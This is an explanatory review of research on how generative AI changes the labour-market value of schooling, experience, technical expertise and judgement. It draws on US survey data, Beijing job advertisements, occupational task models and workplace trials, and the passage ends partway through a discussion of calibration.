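Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested their model on data from the US Current Population Survey, a government survey of households, from January 2018 to June 2026. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. They compared changes in the return to schooling, measured in log points per year of school, between the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and the quarter least exposed. Studies of this kind usually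 compare changes in pay.

| Occupations | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed quarter | 7.48 | 6.94 | −0.54 |
| Least exposed quarter | 1.70 | 1.71 | +0.01 |

The relative fall of 0.55 log points per year of schooling lowers the premium for four years of schooling within an exposed occupation from about 35% to about 32%. Given sampling error alone, the fall per year could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9 log points.

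The return to experience changed as the model predicts. In exposed occupations, the return to another year of work rose by 0.26 log points for people with three years of experience and fell by 0.12 for people with twenty-five. The change switches from positive to negative at about 18 years in the main estimate, and at between 13 and 19 years with more flexible curves. The late-career fall is less certain than the early-career rise, because there were signs that the gap was already moving before ChatGPT.

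Graduates in exposed jobs do not seem to have experienced the outcome in which everyone gains and the premium merely shrinks. A worker in an exposed occupation with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience earned about 3% less than if pay there had kept pace with pay in the least exposed occupations. This loss is relative, so pay could still have risen in both groups.

Several checks support the finding. A placebo test that dated the shock to January 2020 and used only data up to the end of 2021 found a change of −0.02 log points, so the method does not produce a fall around every large disruption. In the years before ChatGPT, the gap in returns between the two groups of occupations was steady. The fall was still 0.49 when the researchers left out computing and mathematical occupations, where many firms were laying people off at the time, so programmers alone did not cause the result.

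The researchers also checked for selection, a change in who works in exposed occupations that could be mistaken for a change in what employers pay for. Average schooling in those occupations rose by only 0.02 years relative to the others, and average age by 0.3 years. But the survey does not measure ability. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen, and if those who remain are unusually able, selection may explain part of the apparent gain from early experience.

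Other results make it harder to attribute the fall to AI making codified knowledge easier to get. The estimated fall was 0.91 log points in the first year after ChatGPT, 0.35 in the second, 0.12 in the third and 1.01 in the fourth, which is not the pattern one would expect from a technology that kept improving and spreading. Comparing the least exposed quarter of occupations with the next quarter, where exposure is still low, gives a fall of 0.49, nearly as large as the main result. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that the return gap between those two groups was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and that the return to experience did not change in that comparison. Even so, schooling can evidently lose value in one group of occupations relative to another for reasons unrelated to AI.

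The estimate also depends on the choice of exposure score. With the task-based score of Eloundou and colleagues, the return to schooling fell by 0.42 log points, close to the main estimate. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues divided occupations by exposure to image generation alone, it fell by 0.70. With exposure to language modelling alone, it fell by only 0.14, too little to distinguish from zero. If chatbots were lowering the return by supplying written knowledge, the larger fall should have been in jobs exposed to language models. The researchers treat this split as exploratory because the two scores are strongly correlated. The evidence that the return to schooling fell in highly exposed jobs is fairly good, but the evidence for the mechanism in the model is much weaker.

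### The dispute over top earners

In a 2026 working paper, Absawy used the same survey with AI exposure scores and found a rising education premium. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who discuss the paper, think the treatment of very high earners may explain this result.

To protect privacy, the Census Bureau does not publish the exact pay of the highest earners, a practice called top-coding. Until March 2023, it recorded all weekly pay above $2,884.61 (about $150,000 a year) as $2,884.61. In April 2023, it began to replace the cap with the average pay of the top 3% of earners, recalculated each month. Suppose a lawyer earned $4,000 a week throughout and the top 3% averaged $4,500. The lawyer's recorded pay would jump from about $2,885 to $4,500 without any raise.

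Such jumps affect the most exposed occupations much more than the least exposed, because top-codes make up 11.5% of the records in the first group and 0.7% in the second. Among people with postgraduate degrees in exposed occupations, the share is 19%. A researcher who took the recorded values literally could therefore conclude that the education premium rose in exposed jobs soon after ChatGPT's release, even if nobody's pay had changed.

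Levy Yeyati and colleagues instead treat a top-coded wage as an unknown amount above a minimum, and assume that the logarithm of pay follows a bell curve. When they treated the new values as actual wages, the fall in the return to schooling shrank from 0.55 to 0.09 log points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In a fairer test, they applied the old cap of $2,884.61 both before and after ChatGPT, and the fall was 0.53 log points. With lower caps of $2,500 and $2,000, it was 0.40 and 0.45.

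The change of rule therefore did not create the fall that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report. Taking the new values literally removed the fall from their data but did not turn it into a rise, so the change may not fully explain Absawy's result either. Other differences between the two studies probably matter too. For instance, Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate the returns to schooling and experience together and let the effect of experience vary over a career.

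The public data also can't show how pay above the cap differs by education. If AI has mainly raised the pay of highly educated lawyers and executives who already earned more than $150,000, the true education premium may have risen without any of these methods detecting it. The estimates with a constant cap are more convincing for most graduates, who earn less than that.

### Job advertisements in Beijing

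Evidence from China supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024, averaged by neighbourhood, and five language models' scores of each occupation's exposure to AI. After ChatGPT's release, a neighbourhood whose 2018 exposure was one standard deviation higher than another's had advertised pay about 14% lower than its earlier path would suggest. This estimate allows for technology regulation, the recovery from the pandemic and the property slump. The shortfall was larger in 2023 than in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant.

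He and colleagues also found that higher exposure went with higher advertised pay in jobs that required little education. This advantage shrank as the required education rose, and became a disadvantage where employers asked for a master's degree or more. We would expect this pattern if AI helps least those people who already have the most codified knowledge.

But this comparison pools the years before and after ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show that the pattern began with the release. When He and colleagues tested for a change after the release, the estimate had the expected sign but could easily have arisen by chance. They also observed what employers offered and required, not what the people hired were paid or had studied. Because they averaged over neighbourhoods, a change in the mix of jobs on offer could look like a change in the reward for education. Some of the estimates are also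 hard to believe. One, taken literally, means that a standard deviation more of required schooling roughly triples advertised pay. The direction of the result is more credible than its size, though both come from a single city.

### Which schooling lost value?

The American and Chinese studies both measure years of schooling without regard to field, so neither can show whether general education or technical training lost more. If half the graduates in exposed occupations had studied technical subjects and half general ones, an average fall of 0.55 log points could mean that both groups lost 0.55, that technical graduates lost 1.1 and general graduates lost nothing, or the reverse.

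The American estimates compare people within the same occupation, so they would also miss any benefit general education has in helping people leave a declining occupation for a better one.

The model of Levy Yeyati and colleagues treats all schooling as codified knowledge and counts practice only after people leave school, so it doesn't cover practice-based courses. But its logic suggests that courses made up mostly of codified knowledge, whether general or technical, should lose the most value, and that courses built on practice should keep more of their value.

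In preliminary results from data on how people use Microsoft's AI tools, Valdes-Bobes (2025) found that occupations with more educated workers were more exposed both to AI doing the work and to AI assisting with it. The same schooling can therefore prepare someone for tasks that AI takes over and for tasks that AI helps with, which is another reason not to equate schooling with replaceable knowledge.

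Debowy, Epstein and Weiss (2026), of the Taub Center in Israel, come closer to measuring what general education is supposed to provide. They used an international survey that tests adults' foundational skills, such as literacy and numeracy, instead of counting years of schooling. Workers in occupations where AI is likely to replace labour had stronger foundational skills and higher wages. But a given improvement in those skills raised pay by about as much in these occupations as in others, with no statistically significant difference.

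This gives no sign that AI has made basic general skills less valuable in exposed jobs, but it does not prove that their value has held up, because it compares occupations, not two points in time. In the American figures, by contrast, a year of schooling brought over four times as much extra pay in exposed occupations as in unexposed ones. Perhaps exposed jobs pay well for schooling because of subject knowledge or the diploma rather than literacy and numeracy, but this is only a guess, since the two studies cover different countries and use different methods.

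### If AI supplies the context instead

The argument so far assumes that AI is good at what is in textbooks and poor at what people learn on the job. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, make nearly the opposite assumption. They divide knowledge into general knowledge, useful to a whole community, and context-specific knowledge about one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know how diseases work and what is wrong with a particular patient. In their main model, AI supplies only the context-specific kind. They reason that textbooks and the internet had already made general knowledge widely available, so what AI agents add is advice fitted to the individual.

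In simplified form, the expected value of a decision is:

value = G(X) × [a + b × G(Y)]

X is general knowledge, and Y is context-specific knowledge, which comes from a person's own effort and from AI. G is the probability of getting each part right, a is the value of general knowledge alone, and b is the value of the two together. Context-specific knowledge has no value alone. For example, a doctor who sees the symptoms but does not understand the disease cannot treat it.

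Suppose a is 0, b is 1, and a doctor has a 50% chance of reading the patient's situation correctly. Raising the chance of understanding the disease from 80% to 90% then raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, from 40% to 45%. If AI lifts the chance of reading the situation correctly to 90%, the same improvement in general knowledge adds 9 points, from 72% to 81%. AI therefore makes general knowledge more valuable, but it makes the doctor's own effort to learn about the patient less valuable because it already provides most of what that effort would reveal.

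If schooling stands for general knowledge and experience for knowledge of context, the model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts a higher return to schooling and a lower return to experience. The American data show a lower return to schooling and a higher return to early experience, which fits the model of Levy Yeyati and colleagues better. The data also show a lower return to late-career experience, which fits either model. This is a loose test, because Acemoglu and colleagues do not model wages or schooling, and their model assumes that everyone in a community shares the same general knowledge.

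The disagreement is about whether people must understand a subject themselves to use AI's advice about a particular case. If they must, AI raises the value of what they learned at school, but if AI can supply the understanding along with the advice, that value falls. The answer may differ between tasks and change as the systems improve. The same AI system can explain accounting rules to a student and, with access to a firm's accounts, flag a suspicious invoice for a manager.

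Acemoglu and colleagues focus mainly on how general knowledge changes over time. It goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear, and people renew it as a by-product of solving their own problems. A software engineer who fixes a rare bug, for example, may post the solution on a public forum. If AI solves the problem, the engineer learns less and shares less. The community then knows less, which makes learning less worthwhile for the next person. In the model, general knowledge can eventually disappear if people cut their effort by more than about 4% for each 1% fall in the reward for learning.

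*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, and that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend now that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version in which AI generates new knowledge. In that version, general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but people still learn less than they otherwise would. The evidence so far is partial. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, but that is only one site in one field.

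According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, collective knowledge should last better in professions with mandatory training, because people there cannot cut back on learning so easily. The research also implies that a wage premium can understate what education is worth. If one person's learning also benefits everyone else, wages may stop rewarding general knowledge while society still needs people to acquire it.

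## When AI raises or lowers the value of technical expertise

A trained worker does many tasks, and only some of them need the training. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that technical knowledge gains value when AI takes over the simple tasks and loses value when AI takes over the ones that people spent years learning to do. Studies that count years of schooling, such as the one by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, miss this difference, because two people with equally long training can hold jobs that AI affects in opposite ways.

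### Two kinds of clerk

In 1980 American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of the day on work that software would later do. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and calculated prices. The routine-task model would predict similar futures for the two jobs, but they went in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson give these figures, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation:

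| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their number fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number grew by 175%. Inventory clerks started out slightly better paid, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46% more.

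Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic bookkeeping. This left them with complex reconciliations and other problems that need specialised knowledge, so fewer people could do the job. Inventory clerks had needed training for their tracking and pricing calculations. Once scanners and inventory systems did these, the job was mostly counting, stocking and weighing, which almost anyone can do.

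Online retailers also hired huge numbers of warehouse workers during those four decades, which could explain the growth in inventory jobs. But extra demand alone would normally raise pay, and pay fell, so easier entry probably mattered too. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen simply because each could do more and firms needed only so much accounting. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this as a plausible alternative to their own explanation.

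### Why pay can rise and then drop

In Autor and Thompson's model, people differ in their level of expertise, e, and anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. A job is a bundle of tasks, and each worker must do all the tasks in the bundle that machines can't. Machines can do every task up to a level I, which rises over time. If a job's hardest task is at level j, a person can enter the job when:

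e ≥ j or I ≥ j

Suppose that workers' expertise is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that a job's hardest task is at level 0.6. When machines can do tasks only up to level 0.3, the 40% of workers with expertise above 0.6 can do the job. When machines reach 0.5, the same 40% qualify, because machines still cannot do the hardest task. Each of these workers spends more time on the hardest tasks while machines do the rest cheaply, so each produces and earns more. When machines reach 0.6, everyone qualifies, and pay drops to the level of unskilled work. People still do the job because every job in the model includes some simple tasks that machines cannot do.

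The same training can therefore gain value for years and then lose it abruptly. Real jobs would change less suddenly, but the model suggests it is risky to choose a course because pay in the occupation has risen while AI took over its routine work. Pay could keep rising, or AI could be close to doing the task that keeps other people out of the occupation.

Automation does not always start with the simplest tasks, and within one occupation it can first lower the expertise required and later raise it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes how Amazon's inventory systems removed most of the thinking from warehouse jobs. The company now wants robots to do much of the physical work, which could leave fewer jobs, but more technical and better-paid ones.

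### Evidence from 303 occupations

To test the idea beyond two kinds of clerk, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise a task takes by the wording of its official description. They reasoned that specialists develop their own words for things that outsiders seldom discuss. A word counts as expert if it is rare and makes the subject of the text easy to predict. "Elasticity" qualifies because it usually comes up in economics. "Pernicious" is also rare but doesn't qualify, because it appears in writing on subjects ranging from law to medicine.

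They then compared the tasks of 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. Software matched descriptions that meant the same thing in different words, and the unmatched tasks were those that had disappeared or were new. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computer systems.

When an occupation's average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8% more than it otherwise would have, and its employment grew by about 5% less. Pay tended to be higher in occupations that lost simple tasks and lower in those that lost hard ones. By contrast, an occupation whose number of tasks grew by 10% tended to have both about 3% higher pay and about 14% more jobs.

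These are averages with a lot of variation around them. Changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remained after allowing for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation. The averages also don't show that automation caused the changes. To test this more strictly, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Relative pay fell in the occupations predicted to become simpler and rose in those predicted to become harder.

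The same test showed no statistically significant effect on employment until Autor and Thompson left out four occupations that had shrunk drastically, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. Machines took over nearly all the tasks in those jobs, which the model doesn't allow for. The evidence for the model's predictions about pay is therefore stronger than the evidence for its predictions about employment. Autor and Thompson also couldn't tell how much of the fall in average pay in simplified jobs came from lower pay for existing workers and how much came from less expert people joining.

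Expertise in this sense is different from education. Among occupations with the same share of graduates, those with one standard deviation more expertise paid about 15% more in 1980 and 19% more in 2018. Electricians, who usually learn through technical training, ranked at the 75th percentile for expertise and earned about 36% more than proofreaders, whose work relies on general schooling and who ranked at the 25th.

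The study shows that scarce technical knowledge earns more, but it can't compare that reward with the reward for reasoning or judgement, so it doesn't show that technical training beats general education. Its measure favours technical knowledge because it counts specialised vocabulary, and people usually describe general abilities in ordinary words. Managers' tasks, such as finding ways to improve efficiency, got low scores for this reason, and within management the occupations with higher scores tended to pay less.

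### Senior engineers, junior engineers and nurses

A task that is simple for experienced staff can be expert work for junior staff, as in the Dallas Fed's argument about new graduates. In software, Autor and Thompson expect senior engineers' pay to rise as AI writes standard code and fixes routine bugs, leaving them more time to design systems. But employers paid junior engineers mainly to write working code. Under Autor and Thompson's framework, entry-level pay should fall and the number of jobs may rise, as the field opens to people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills.

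AI that diagnoses complex conditions could lower doctors' pay and raise that of nurse practitioners, who could take on work that only doctors do now. Nurse practitioners would gain only if the rules let them do that work, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to resist. Licensing can therefore preserve the value of technical training even after the knowledge it teaches has become easy to get.

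Early evidence supports part of this. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. Over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks. The prediction of more entry-level jobs has less support so far. Employment of young workers has fallen in the American occupations most exposed to AI, possibly because firms give the work to experienced staff with AI instead of to newcomers with less training.

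AI may also create new kinds of technical work, such as running systems that don't exist yet. About 60% of American workers in 2018 were in specialities that did not exist in 1940. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* attributes the extra pay in new occupations to how few people can do the work. But the workers who benefit are seldom the ones who were harmed. Autor and Thompson point out that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers.

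### Work beyond a person's training

When AI supplies missing knowledge, people can also do work they never trained for, which economists call task expansion. This could raise the return to a short or general education, because people could move into specialised work without a specialised degree. The added competition that Althoff and Reichardt expect could also lower the return to a specialised degree.

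Brosch, Langer and colleagues tested this in *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (October 2026) with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve vocational schools in Germany, where about 60% of the workforce has an apprenticeship qualification. The apprentices specialised in either developing applications or connecting and running computer systems. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group individual ChatGPT Pro accounts, while the others worked without the internet, as they would in their exams. Everyone first did the same kind of baseline task without AI, then one task from the national curriculum and two harder tasks that went beyond it and required the skills of an early-career software or network engineer.

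AI raised apprentices' scores by 44 percentage points on the task within their curriculum and by 26 to 31 points on the tasks beyond it, roughly doubling performance. Part of the improvement came from apprentices who attempted a task they would otherwise have left blank. Their understanding did not suffer, at least on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards.

AI helped apprentices most with work they had already studied, which in one way favours technical training. Brosch and colleagues see this as consistent with evidence that AI works best when its users know the field. But gains also tended to be larger on tasks that apprentices did badly without AI, so task difficulty may explain some of the pattern.

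Apprentices' gains from AI did not vary systematically with their schooling before training. If a longer general education made people much better at using AI for technical work, the trial should have shown some sign of it. However, everyone in the trial had almost completed the same kind of technical training, which could have evened out earlier differences. The finding also concerns how much AI helped, not who performed best.

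Comparing AI users with people who had no internet makes AI look more useful than it would be at work, where anyone can search for an answer. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial with a more realistic control group at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited 986 consultants to do data science tasks, and 487 completed them. More than 60% had never written code or knew only the basics. One group used GPT-4 after brief training, and the other was trained to use Google and the websites that programmers consult. The benchmark was the scores of 44 of the firm's data scientists, who worked without AI.

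| Task | Gain from AI (percentage points) | Remaining gap to data scientists (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to clean and combine data | 49 | 14 |
| Understanding statistics | 20 | 12 |
| Building a predictive model | 18 | 26 |

The coding gap was small enough to have arisen by chance, but the other gaps were not. AI narrowed the gap least on the predictive task, which was the most open-ended because participants had to choose a method and decide what to measure. When the consultants later answered technical questions without AI, those who had used it did no better than those who had not. The AI users also became more confident that GPT-4 could solve problems it could not.

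The BCG Henderson Institute, the research arm of the consultancy BCG, concludes that workers with AI can come close enough to expert performance to carry out new tasks, though they don't replace experts. Several of the researchers worked for BCG and another for OpenAI, so a positive conclusion is unsurprising, but the figures support it. They don't show that a general education made the consultants good at using AI, because the trial had no group of less educated people and the consultants had already come through a demanding selection process.

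Neither trial measured pay. In Autor and Thompson's framework, when AI lets many more people do a kind of work, that work becomes more productive but pays less. A philosophy graduate who can now use AI to analyse data has another job option, but so does everyone else with access to the same system, and that competition would lower the pay.

### Breadth or depth

The case for interdisciplinary education rests on the assumption that AI will make specialist expertise easy to obtain. The scarce skill would then be knowing enough about several fields to see what a problem needs and combine the answers. The opposing view is that people need specialist expertise to direct AI and catch its mistakes.

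People who use AI at work disagree about whether it raises or lowers the value of technical expertise. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a contract and supplies partner who had helped write a proposal in an unfamiliar field felt that AI had let them contribute more than many people with experience in that field could. Another participant, who trained workers in the power sector, advised people to use AI only within their own expertise, because outside it they could not check the output for false information. The partner's view is weaker evidence, because someone new to a field cannot easily judge the quality of work in it.

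In a larger test, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) asked 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household products, to develop ideas for real business problems. The participants, who came from research and development or commercial roles, worked alone or in pairs with one person from each group, with or without AI. Without AI, the researchers tended to propose technical solutions and the commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced balanced proposals, and people who worked alone with AI matched the quality of pairs without it.

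This result may well weaken the case for studying two fields, even though combining them clearly had value. The company used to need a second employee to bring the other field's knowledge, and AI could supply it. Everyone in the trial was an experienced professional with a field of their own, so it shows that specialists can gain breadth from AI but doesn't show whether generalists can gain depth. If AI can provide both, a broad education has no special advantage.

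In the trial, AI improved the ideas that people came up with but did little to help them pick the best ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that people's judgement still matters in choosing between ideas. The trial did not examine whether that judgement comes from commercial experience, technical knowledge or general education.

The distance between a task and a person's own field also seems to matter. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG Group, a British trading firm whose web analysts normally planned and wrote articles for its website. Marketing specialists, whose work is similar, and technology specialists, whose work is not, tried the same job. According to Fortune (2026), AI effectively eliminated the differences between the groups when they planned an article. When they wrote it, the marketers with AI performed as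 well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists with AI still did worse.

The technically trained people fell short here, in a task that was mostly writing. AI can evidently produce fluent text, but it did not give them the web analysts' skill in producing a good article. This is some evidence that knowing a field is valuable, including a field that isn't technical. But the experiment involved only 78 workers (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). Dividing them into three occupations, each with and without AI, leaves six groups of about 13 people, too few to say precisely where AI stops helping.

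The consultants' results are better evidence for the value of technical depth. With AI, consultants who could code competently finished only 5 points behind the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. On the open-ended predictive task, AI raised their scores by 27 points, against 18 for the consultants as a whole, though they still finished 20 points behind the data scientists. Coding experience had made little difference on that task in the control group. Some technical knowledge therefore helped people get more out of AI where the problem was least well defined.

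Expertise does not always protect people from AI's mistakes. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which professionals' accuracy fell by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a problem beyond its abilities. The problem was close to their daily work, but many failed to notice that the AI's output was misleading.

Skill in using AI may matter separately from breadth and depth. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject, some of them with a language model. Their competence in interacting with AI predicted how much it improved their performance, but their grades and prior knowledge did not. Similarly, the German apprentices whose self-rated AI literacy was above the median generally gained more, mainly because of their ability to use AI effectively rather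 than their understanding of how it works.

These two studies measured people's skill at working with AI but did not trace where it came from, so they do not show that a short course in using AI is better than a longer education. The skill may come from clear writing or careful reasoning, which schools teach in many subjects. In a broader sample of British adults described in *AI and jobs*, ChatGPT improved everyone's work without narrowing the gaps between education groups or between occupations. This conflicts with the narrowing that Cruces and colleagues found.

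On this evidence, a person who knows one field well and can follow the neighbouring ones is better placed than someone who knows a little about many. This counts against both a very narrow technical course and a general education without a main subject. The evidence is less useful for choosing between a history degree and an engineering degree, because both can give a student depth.

### When AI does most of the technical work

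In most of these trials, a person did the work and AI helped. At the leading AI companies, these roles have largely reversed for programming. Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). The company's engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. In the third quarter, each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

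Anthropic is not a typical employer. It builds the model, its engineers are unusually skilled, and writing code is only part of their job. Still, writing code was until recently the main practical skill taught in programming courses, and these figures suggest that a firm can now have AI do most of it. AI may also take over some of the directing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervised. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

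The results from Boston Consulting Group are the most outdated. The researchers chose tasks that GPT-4 could guide a person through but could not solve alone. A trial with the same tasks today would probably find a smaller gap between the consultants and the data scientists, and might find that the consultants added little to what the AI could do alone. The benchmark is also outdated because the data scientists worked without AI, which few would do now. A firm choosing between a consultant and a data scientist today would want to know how they compare when both use AI.

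The limit that technology specialists reached at IG Group depended on the firm's own AI tool, so the study, published in September 2025, is little evidence of where the limit is now. The apprentice trial is the most recent, and its plan was registered in October 2025 (Brosch 2025, *New Technologies and Productivity*). Even in that trial, the larger gain on familiar work may not last if newer systems need less guidance. The finding that consultants did not retain what they had done with AI is less likely to become outdated, because it depends on how people learn and not on how good the model is.

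If AI writes the code, the case for technical depth rests on the need to direct the AI and check its work. At 45 times the earlier output, no engineer can read all the code as carefully as was normal in 2024. Engineers must rely more on automated tests, samples and other AI systems, and on knowing what the software should do and where it is likely to fail. This work is demanding and, for now, probably raises the value of experienced engineers. It does much less for people trained only to write correct code, and computer science graduates looking for a first job may be affected most.

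The advantage of experienced engineers may also be temporary. Autor and Thompson note that in chess and Go, a person paired with a machine briefly beat both people and machines playing alone, until the machines improved so much that the person no longer helped. They suspect that customer service may be going the same way. They are confident that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040, when a student who starts a degree in 2026 will still have most of a career ahead.

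## Judgement and metacognition in work with AI

Directing AI and checking its work both take judgement, and many defenders of general education think this favours its graduates. They expect employers to pay more for critical thinking and for metacognition, which is monitoring and steering one's own thinking, such as by planning a task or noticing a gap in one's knowledge. Some experimental evidence suggests that metacognition helps people use AI well, but there is much less evidence that metacognition raises pay or that a general education is the best way to acquire it.

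### The argument for judgement

Gilman's *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI* extends to AI the argument that cheap computing raised the value of analytic and interactive work. If AI can produce a hundred drafts at almost no cost, the scarce skill is judging which ones matter. He calls this a "judgment economy". In a corporate law firm, for example, AI can write a sound contract in minutes, but the client still needs someone who can foresee which clause will cause political trouble and negotiate a way round it. He thinks broad study of the sciences, arts and humanities prepares people for such work. He considers deep specialisation risky because the next software update may make a single technical niche obsolete.

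Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who studied literature, gives similar advice. He told a conference in 2026 that young people should avoid "rote programming" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Anthropic billionaire cofounder Jack Clark studied literature, not code*). He expects degrees that combine many subjects with analytical thinking to become more relevant.

Both men are advocates. Gilman, a historian, recommends the way historians think, and Clark generalises from an exceptional career at a company that sells AI. They also seem to disagree about specialisation. Gilman quotes Clark arguing for depth, saying that people must be "extremely intentional" about where they specialise so that they develop the intuition and taste to direct AI. Gilman himself says that people need enough hands-on experience to assess AI's results. If judgement comes from experience in a field, an apprenticeship or an engineering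 degree may develop it as well as a humanities degree does.

It is also unclear how long people will keep doing this work. Gilman concedes that progress may overturn several of his claims about what AI cannot do. Clark's company estimates that Claude already leads part of its research.

### Knowing when to delegate

An invented case shows how judgement can complement AI. Suppose an AI system is right in 80% of cases of every kind. A worker is right in 90% of familiar cases, which make up half the total, and in 60% of unfamiliar ones. Without AI, the worker is right 75% of the time. With AI, the result depends on which cases the worker delegates:

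- unfamiliar cases only: ½ × 90% + ½ × 80% = 85%
- every case: 80%
- familiar cases only: ½ × 80% + ½ × 60% = 70%

Delegating the familiar half of the cases is worse than having no AI. A worker who can't tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones does best to delegate everything, so being able to tell them apart adds 5 percentage points. The table shows how that gain changes with the AI's accuracy. It compares delegating only the unfamiliar half with the better of keeping everything or delegating everything.

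| AI accuracy | Keep everything | Delegate everything | Delegate unfamiliar half | Gain from knowing when to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 75% | 0 |
| 70% | 75% | 70% | 80% | 5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 82.5% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 5 |
| 90% | 75% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 95% | 75% | 95% | 92.5% | 0 |

The gain from knowing when to delegate is largest when the AI is about as accurate as the worker overall. Once the AI reaches 95% accuracy, it beats the worker even on familiar cases, so delegating every case gives the best results and knowing when to delegate adds nothing. A skill that complements AI at one level of accuracy can therefore lose its value as AI improves.

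Workers must also judge the AI's accuracy correctly. A worker who thinks that the 80% system is right 95% of the time will delegate everything and get 80% accuracy when 85% was possible. One who thinks it is right only 55% of the time will delegate nothing and stay at 75%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) explores both errors in a formal model. In that model, underestimating the AI discourages workers from delegating too much, but they also lose some of the gains from using it.

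The invented case assumes that the AI is equally reliable on every kind of task. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, instead considers an AI that may answer one question correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same. The payoff from using it on a task is:

payoff = 1 − v/q

Here v is the AI's expected error on a task and q is the error the user can tolerate. Working without AI has a payoff of zero. Suppose q is 1, and v is 0.5 on half of a worker's tasks and 2 on the other half. The payoffs from using AI are then 0.5 and −1. A worker who cannot tell the tasks apart would lose on average by using AI for all of them, so works without it. One who can tell them apart uses AI only on the reliable half and gains an average of 0.25 per task across all tasks.

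If a better model halves both errors, the payoffs become 0.75 and 0. Using the AI for everything is then as good as choosing when to use it, so knowing where it is reliable gives no advantage. But if the user moves to work where mistakes matter twice as much, q falls to 0.5, the payoffs return to 0.5 and −1, and the advantage returns. In Gans's full model, knowing where the AI is reliable becomes less valuable as the AI improves but never becomes worthless, because some tasks always fall into gaps in its knowledge. Judgement about AI should therefore keep its value longest where errors have serious consequences or are hard to check, as is often the case in medicine and law.

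A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to these gaps. Gans compares the AI to a bridge that alternates between safe spans of 2 metres and dangerous spans of 8. The average span is 5 metres, but the long ones make up 80% of the distance, so for someone crossing, the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Adding supports to halve every span would make the bridge safer, but the longer spans would still make up 80% of the distance. In the same way, a model can score much better on average and still surprise its users. They have to learn from experience where it fails, which Gans shows is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

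### People who know how often they are right

Calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, is a part of metacognition that researchers can measure fairly precisely. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people in the United States to look at 160 photographs of faces and estimate the probability that each person was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants, chosen at random, also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

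Caplin and colleagues measured participants' ability and calibration using photographs they judged without AI. Ability was the share they got right, and calibration was the gap between their average confidence and that share. For example, someone who was 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time would have a gap of 15 percentage points. About 80% of participants were overconfident.

AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 65.5%. The table applies the study's fitted equation to people one standard deviation above or below average in ability and calibration.

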